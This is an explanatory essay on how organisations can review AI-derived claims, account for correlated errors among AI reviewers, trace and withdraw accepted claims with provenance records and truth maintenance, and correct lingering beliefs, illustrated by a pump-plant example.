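More than twice as many errors now get through. The second reviewer's own record looks the same, because she misses 30% of errors whether or not she defers. A manager who scores the two reviewers separately won't notice the problem. He could detect it by planting known errors among the ordinary claims and counting how many get past both reviewers.

AI reviewers can have the same weakness without deferring to each other, because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, computer programs and answers to questions, all with known correct verdicts. Li and Hai estimated how strongly the models' underlying judgements were correlated, on a scale from 0 (independent)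 to 1 (the models respond to every case in the same way).

The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. The median correlation between repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, so asking one assistant to check a claim three times added almost nothing. Choosing a model from another family may not solve this either. After adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors when they judged bad items.

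| Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 9% |
| AI models with a correlation of 0.6 | 17% |
| The second defers half the time | 19.5% |
| AI models with a correlation of 1 | 30% |

Adding more AI reviewers has a limited effect if a majority decides. In Li and Hai's simplest model, each reviewer's judgement of a case combines a part that all reviewers share with a part of its own. In a very large committee, the individual parts cancel out but the shared part remains. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* (above one half) and the correlation is ρ, the committee's error rate approaches

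Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *p* at 0.7 and ρ at 0.6, the result is 25%. Hundreds of AI reviewers would therefore miss only slightly fewer errors than one of them, which misses 30%.

These correlations come from four sets of test questions and may differ for an organisation's own claims. AI reviewers can still be useful as a first filter because they are cheap and fast. At the plant, though, two assistants that have read the same repair log should not count as two independent opinions about the seal.

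### Speed, stakes and experts' mistakes

Review is slow and sometimes blocks correct claims. When a model correctly contradicts an expert, each week of delay keeps the expert's mistake in place. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are wrong, and each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the correct ones. A single reviewer lets 30 wrong claims through and blocks 90 correct ones. Adding a second, independent reviewer who can also block claims cuts the wrong claims accepted to 9 but raises the number of correct ones blocked to 171. The second reviewer is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong claim does at least about four times as much harm as blocking a correct one.

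A review that tests only the new claim does protect experts' mistakes. An organisation can deal with part of the objection by applying the same test to human claims. Marta's belief about the seal should be checked against the opened pumps, just as the planner's is. The 2026 Federal Reserve guidance makes a similar point about models that rely heavily on expert judgement, and recommends comparing their results with real outcomes to check how good that judgement is.

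The effort put into a review can also depend on the stakes. Suppose a full review takes 40 hours and catches 70% of wrong claims, 10% of claims are wrong, and each misguided repair wastes ten hours. For a checklist entry that governs 200 repairs, the review prevents an average of 140 hours of wasted work. For a prediction about one pump, it prevents 42 minutes. The planner should be free to act on single predictions, and a full review should begin only when he wants to turn them into a rule. Li and Hai found some support for matching review to the stakes. Losses fell by about 16% compared with a simple majority when the number of approvals required was based on the cost of each kind of mistake and on how the models' errors were related. Most of the gain came from taking the costs into account.

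The delay remains a drawback, especially for processes whose benefits nobody has measured in daily work. The hospital's trials are direct evidence from an organisation that testing tools on local cases can reveal problems that published scores do not show. Banks have used effective challenge for 15 years, but that does not show how many errors it prevents. The experimental evidence for recording answers first, warning users and paying bonuses comes mainly from students, online workers and physicians working through test cases. A safeguard that sounds sensible can fail in real work, as written reasons did in Lane and colleagues' field experiment.

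### One claim through a full review

Suppose the planner can't change the checklist until Jonas has reviewed the vibration claim and signed the change. Jonas is an engineer from the company's other site. He knows pumps, gains nothing by accepting or rejecting the claim, and reports to the head of safety.

Jonas first asks the planner to state the claim precisely. The planner writes that misaligned shafts cause solvent pumps to fail, and that realigning the shafts prevents further failures. Since the claim would govern about 200 repairs a year, Jonas decides on a full review. The old checklist stays in force during the review.

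Next, Marta and the planner each write down a diagnosis and their reasons without seeing the other's. Jonas, who suspects the bearings, writes his own before he looks at the model's chart. The planner adds that two AI assistants agree with him. Both assistants worked from the same repair log, so Jonas counts their agreement as one weak piece of evidence. Because the three diagnoses differ, he decides the mechanics need to open some pumps.

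Jonas then compares the model's past forecasts with the plant's records. The model predicted most solvent pump failures in good time, but none of its inputs measures the seal. He approves it for deciding when to inspect a pump, but not for deciding what is wrong with one.

The mechanics open ten solvent pumps that don't vibrate yet. Six have swollen seals, but all ten shafts are straight, so Jonas rejects the claim that misalignment starts the failures. The swollen seals show that Marta is right about the cause but not that her new material will last, so he doesn't accept her remedy yet.

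For the next 40 solvent pump repairs, a coin toss decides whether the mechanics fit the new seal or realign the shaft and fit another seal of the old type. After twelve weeks, two of the 20 pumps with the new seal have leaked, compared with nine of the other 20. If the two repairs were equally good, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time. Both of the pumps that leaked with the new seal have misaligned shafts, though Marta had said misalignment didn't matter on these pumps.

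Jonas blocks the planner's entry and signs a different one, which requires mechanics to fit the new seal on solvent pumps and also check the alignment. He leaves the checklist for all other pumps unchanged because nobody has tested either claim on them. He also has a notice added to the dashboard for solvent pumps, telling mechanics to use the model's forecast to decide when to open the pump and to look at the seal before deciding what to repair.

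## Tracing and withdrawing claims already accepted

Suppose Jonas never reviewed the vibration claim. It has been in the checklist for six months when a mechanic opens a solvent pump and finds a straight shaft and a swollen seal. The planner admits his mistake and deletes the claim from the checklist. But the training note he based on it is still in the shared folder, the buyer is still ordering shims for aligning shafts, and most of the mechanics still think vibration ruins the pumps. To withdraw the claim, staff have to find everything based on it and change what people believe.

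### What a retraction leaves behind

Medical research gives some idea of how much influence a claim keeps after it is withdrawn, because journals announce retractions publicly and researchers cite their sources. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included them in their calculations. A systematic review collects the trials on a question and often pools their results in meta-analyses. When the researchers recalculated 3,902 of these meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the direction of the result changed in 8.4% and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Reviews with badly distorted conclusions had supplied evidence for 157 guideline documents. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*,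 only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Half of the retracted trials had been in print for more than 21 months when they were retracted, so many reviewers probably used them in good faith. In about four-fifths of the meta-analyses, neither the direction nor the significance of the result changed, often because other trials supported the same conclusion. An organisation that deleted everything citing a withdrawn claim would therefore lose many sound conclusions. It needs to know what other evidence supports each one. This is usually harder to find out in a company than in medicine, because checklists and budgets rarely cite their sources.

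### Why people keep using withdrawn information

People tend to keep relying on information after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the standard experiment, in which people read a series of short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement implies that carelessness caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. People's reasoning about the fire still reflects the early statement, even when they remember the correction.

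Misinformation's influence after a correction is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining influence equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, where 0 would mean that the correction had removed it completely. In some settings the effect may not exist. *Did he or didn't he?* found a small effect in only one of three experiments on impressions of a person. Researchers also disagree about how well corrections work for scientific topics, as in the exchange between Butler and colleagues and Chan and Albarracín (2025) in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

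Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well if the misinformation came from a credible source, if people saw it repeatedly, or if time passed before the correction. These conditions held at the pump plant, where the vibration claim came from a model that forecasts failures well and the mechanics read it at every repair for six months.

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested one explanation for why people keep relying on retracted claims, which is that they build a mental picture of an event and removing the cause leaves a gap they don't like. In the study, 435 people read a fictional report about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report first blamed a company for dumping chemicals and then retracted this. The original claim had more influence when its source was credible, and the retraction worked better when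 its own source was credible. Credibility mattered only when readers knew the source before reading the statement, which suggests that people judge a source while they are forming the picture and don't go back to revise it. Earlier studies found that supplying another cause weakens the effect but often doesn't remove it.

A general warning about AI is less effective than a correction. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, that used a misleading article ChatGPT had written about economic policy. The article influenced people's reasoning whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT. Adding the product's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no effect. Explaining beforehand why AI text can be wrong lowered trust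 in AI generally but did not reduce the article's influence. A specific rebuttal afterwards reduced that influence, and only the rebuttal and the explanation together eliminated it. Specific warnings also have limits. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, telling people that a video was fake only partly reduced its effect on their judgements of guilt.

The effect could be stronger at the plant than among readers of a news story, because a mechanic may have realigned forty shafts and have a habit to change, while the readers have none. It could also be weaker, because the mechanic can inspect physical evidence such as a swollen seal.

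### What a provenance record has to hold

To find what rests on a claim, the plant needs a record that somebody began when the claim was accepted. For the vibration claim, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Misaligned shafts cause the solvent pumps to fail |
| Source system and version | Pump model 3.2 and its explanation tool |
| Date | 4 March |
| Evidence | A chart that ranks vibration first; no opened pumps |
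| Reviewer | None |
| Status | Accepted |
| Expert view it replaced | Marta: the solvent swells the seal, so fit the new material |
| Claims that depend on it | Repair rule, training note |

A fault in model 3.2 may have produced other wrong claims, and recording the version lets the plant list them all. If an assistant summarises a document, the record needs the versions of both the document and the assistant. *MemShift* (2026), a study of how assistants' stored memories go out of date, tracks both. It notes that a format called MIF can record a source document's version, but the field is optional and the format has no rule for what to do when the document changes. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends also keeping a list of unfinished checks, so that the next revision includes them.

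The last field is the hardest to fill in because a training note may link to a page of the pump manual without depending on it, or depend on a chart that it never mentions. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, makes this point about generated summaries and suggests labelling each link as verified support, loose association or unknown. The plant would then recheck the unknown links by hand.

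When the plant withdraws the claim, it should change the status to "withdrawn" and keep the entry. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for assistants' memory, points out that a withdrawn record is still the correct answer to a question about the past. The plant will need to know what the checklist said in April to find the pumps that got the wrong repair.

### How truth maintenance works

Once a record lists what each claim depends on, software can follow the links. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) described how to do this for programs that solve problems by reasoning. Recent work on assistants' memory usually cites Doyle's 1979 paper, *A Truth Maintenance System*.

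1. The system stores each claim with one or more justifications. A justification lists other claims that the system must currently accept. It can also list claims that the system must not accept.
2. A justification is valid when everything on both lists is as it should be.
3. The system accepts a claim if at least one of its justifications is valid. Doyle calls an accepted claim "in" and any other claim "out".
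4. When a claim goes out, the system finds every justification that required it. These justifications are no longer valid, and any claim left without a valid one goes out as well.
5. The system repeats the previous step until nothing more changes.

A claim that is out isn't necessarily false. The system merely has no valid reason on record for believing it.

The list of claims that must not be accepted is useful for provisional beliefs. The plant could accept a model's diagnosis unless a mechanic opens the pump and finds evidence against it. If a mechanic later records such a finding, the diagnosis loses its justification and is no longer accepted.

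### Five claims at the plant

In this example, a separate inspection found that mechanics had refitted some pumps with misaligned shafts. That finding was correct but unrelated to the solvent pumps' failures.

| Claim | Justification | After the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: misaligned shafts cause the solvent pumps to fail | The model's output, unless an opened pump contradicts it | Out |
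| Rule: realign the shaft at every solvent pump repair | The prediction | Out |
| Training note: check the alignment after refitting a pump | The prediction, or separately the inspection | In |
| Parts budget: buy shims for 200 realignments | The rule | Out |
| Inspection: some refitted pumps have misaligned shafts | The inspector's measurements | In |

When the mechanic records the straight shaft and the swollen seal, the system withdraws the prediction. It then looks for justifications that required the prediction, and finds the rule's only justification and one of the training note's two. It withdraws the rule but keeps the note, because the inspection still supports it. Next it withdraws the budget, which depended on the rule. Nothing depended on the budget, so the process stops, with the training note and the inspection still accepted.

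The result depends on how the note's reasons were entered. If the prediction and the inspection had been entered as a single justification, the note would have depended on both and would have been withdrawn. The person who files a claim therefore has to decide whether each reason is enough on its own or whether the reasons are sufficient only together.

The note may also need editing. If it says "check the alignment, because misaligned shafts make solvent pumps leak", the instruction is still valid but the explanation is wrong. Records kept for whole documents instead of separate claims wouldn't show this. Withdrawing the budget also doesn't undo the purchase of shims that the buyer has already paid for.

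Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose there had been no inspection, and the rule and the training note each cited the other. After the prediction was withdrawn, each would still appear to have a reason, but the system would withdraw both because neither has support from outside the circle. This matters for assistants that retrieve generated documents, since those documents can easily end up citing each other.

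The system can also follow the links backwards, from a belief to the assumptions behind it. If realigned pumps keep leaking, this contradicts the belief that realignment prevents leaks, and the system can record that the assumptions behind that belief can't all be true. It can't determine which assumption is wrong, so somebody still has to open a pump to find out.

### Tests on assistants' memory

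*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called Tether on long simulated conversations with AI assistants that remember earlier work. In one conversation, an assistant checks a software library that uses a model signed with a security key, and the library passes. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The assistant finds its old note that the library passed, which was true at the time, and publishes the library. Neither the note nor the user's message about the revocation mentioned both the library and the key.

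An assistant with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that should have failed because of something they depended on. Letting it see its entire memory at once reduced this only to 25%. Tether stores with each result the exact version of everything it depends on. Before the assistant reads its memory, Tether follows these links and marks a result as unsettled if anything it depends on has failed. With Tether, the assistant published 0.3% of the failing items and needed 37% fewer checks than an assistant that checked everything.

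A simpler method is to distrust every stored result as soon as anything fails. This was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. At the plant, it would mean suspending the whole checklist because of one bad line. That might be sensible for a day while somebody traces the links, but mechanics would soon start ignoring suspensions if they happened every month.

Tether did so well partly because the conversations stated each dependency next to the result it supported. When the dependencies came up in separate sessions, the assistant published between 9.4% and 22.1% of failing items, a higher share than before. Less capable language models also missed links. Workplace information is probably scattered in the same way, because the planner might give his reason in a meeting and edit the checklist a week later. Wang and colleagues found an improvement over ordinary memory with real software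 security notices, but they did not test company rules or manuals.

Other systems have the same difficulty finding the links. *PACMI*'s current tests use links annotated by humans. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) returns every recorded dependent of a withdrawn statement in a conversation, but it can't find dependents that weren't recorded. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements about dependencies can cause both missed and needless revisions. *TRACE* (2026) therefore searches in two stages, either of which can still miss a link. One model suggests many possible dependencies, then another checks whether the later evidence undermines the earlier statement. For example, a change of destination can undermine a travel recommendation, but a conversation about trains doesn't.

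Someone still has to correct an outdated document after finding it. A spreadsheet recalculates the same way each time, but an assistant that rewrites the training note could introduce a new mistake. The rewritten note therefore needs a review before mechanics use it, just as a new claim does.

### Expiry dates and recall notices

Truth maintenance starts only when somebody notices that a claim is wrong. An expiry date prompts a check even if nobody has noticed an error. Suppose the plant has 240 model-derived entries in its checklists and each expires after a year, so about 20 come up for renewal each month. If 24 of the entries are wrong and each year's checks catch half of the wrong ones that remain, 12 are left after one year, six after two and three after three. If staff renew entries without checking them, all 24 are still there after three years, each with three more signatures that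 make it look reliable.

Correct claims expire too. If Marta has retired and nobody else can confirm that the new seal works, deleting the entry automatically would lose that knowledge. An expired entry should therefore stay in use, visibly marked, until somebody has checked it, unless a mistake could be dangerous.

An event can be a better trigger for a new check than a date. Tether prompts a new check whenever a newer version of something a result depends on appears, even if the old version still works. At the plant, the trigger could be a new solvent, a new seal supplier or an updated model. However, Tether keeps prompting after a successful check for as long as the newer version is on record. The plant should record the check so that the same event doesn't prompt another one.

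After the plant withdraws a claim, it has to tell people. In Wang and colleagues' simulated conversations, each notice named only the item that had failed, so the assistant had to work out what else was affected. The plant's recall notice should list the rule and the budget as well as the prediction, state that the training note still applies, and name the pumps that got the wrong repair.

The experiments on corrections suggest that the notice should say what does cause the failures, since a bare retraction leaves readers without an explanation. The planner should send it himself, because Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. His name and the inspection results should come first, because credibility had no effect in Hey and colleagues' experiment when readers learned of it too late. A notice could begin, "I was wrong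 about the solvent pumps. We opened ten, and the solvent had swollen the seals in six." These suggestions take little effort to follow, but none of the experiments tested them on mechanics receiving recall notices.

Tracing a claim quickly also matters, because more work comes to depend on it while people look for its origin. West Midlands Police spent weeks looking for the origin of a claim before giving Parliament the right explanation.

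### Restoring the displaced view

After the withdrawal, the checklist has no instruction for solvent pumps. If the plant has kept Marta's view on file, it can put her rule back the same day.

Doyle's method can do this automatically. The plant stores the rule "fit the new seal on solvent pumps" with Marta's observations as its justification, on condition that the planner's realignment rule is out. While the realignment rule is in, the seal rule is out but stays on file. As soon as the realignment rule goes out, the seal rule comes back in without anyone having to remember it.

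The file has to contain Marta's reasons as well as her conclusion. "Marta prefers a different seal" would be useless to someone who has never met her. The file needs the material, the supplier, photographs of swollen seals and the solvent they were exposed to. Even then, it won't capture some of her know-how, such as how a failing seal feels when she turns the shaft.

The plant should restore her rule provisionally, with its own review date, because the planner's mistake doesn't prove that her new seal will last. If the plant has changed its solvent in the meantime, somebody should test the seal before the mechanics fit it everywhere.

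### Banning an action or finding the missing variable

After the vibration claim is withdrawn, the planner might add a rule against realigning the shafts of solvent pumps. This could do harm, because the two pumps that leaked despite new seals in Jonas's trial both had misaligned shafts.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* contrasts banning what a failed rule required with looking for the variable the rule left out. In one example, a customer support rule required showing empathy before discussing solutions. A customer who only wanted to know the amount of a refund grew more annoyed with each sympathetic reply. Banning empathy would be the wrong lesson, because empathy helps other customers. The missing variable was the kind of response the customer needed.

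The method finds the missing variable by comparing a case where the rule worked with a similar one where it failed, and looking for a single difference that explains the result. The planner could compare two pumps of the same type and age, one carrying water and the other solvent. Realignment stopped the leak in the water pump, but the solvent pump leaked again, so the missing variable is probably the fluid. If the pumps also differed in age, he would need another pair to separate the effect of age from that of the fluid.

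The new rule then begins with the question "What fluid does this pump carry?" If the answer is solvent, the mechanic checks the seal first. If he can't tell, the rule names someone who can. This is also a better instruction for an AI assistant than "use judgement on difficult pumps", because it specifies which fact is missing.

There may be further variables. The paper gives a formula for how confident people can be after a run of cases without a surprise. If each repair has a probability *p* of revealing a new variable, the probability that *T* repairs in a row reveal none is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. After 30 such repairs, staff at the plant can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 9.5%, provided that the repairs are independent and typical of future ones, and that mechanics report their failures. A run without surprises may only mean that mechanics have stopped reporting them, which the paper calls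 "silence-induced false stability". The paper supports its method with worked examples, not with a trial in an organisation.

### What people have passed on by word of mouth

The main limit of all these methods is that they follow written links, so they miss claims that people learn from conversation. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* describes Orr's study of copier technicians, who used "war stories" about cases missing from the official documents to diagnose machines. Such stories preserve correct knowledge that a manual leaves out, but they can spread a wrong claim just as well.

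Suppose the plant's files show that 12 mechanics opened the checklist entry about vibration. If each of them explained it to two colleagues who never opened it, 36 people have learned the claim. A recall notice to those 12 mechanics would reach a third of them. A notice to the whole workshop would reach more of them, but those who heard the claim from a trusted colleague may not connect it with a notice about model 3.2.

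Recording more conversations could make things worse. According to the paper, people may stop sharing stories of failure if each one becomes a permanent record with their name on it. The plant would then lose accounts like Marta's along with the planner's.

The plant can instead spread the correction the same way the claim spread. A mechanic who opened one of the pumps could show the swollen seal to each shift and explain what happened. A month later, a supervisor could ask ten randomly chosen mechanics what they would check first on a leaking solvent pump. If three say the shaft, the claim is still circulating, and the supervisor can show them a seal. These steps won't reach contractors who learned the repair at the plant and have since left.
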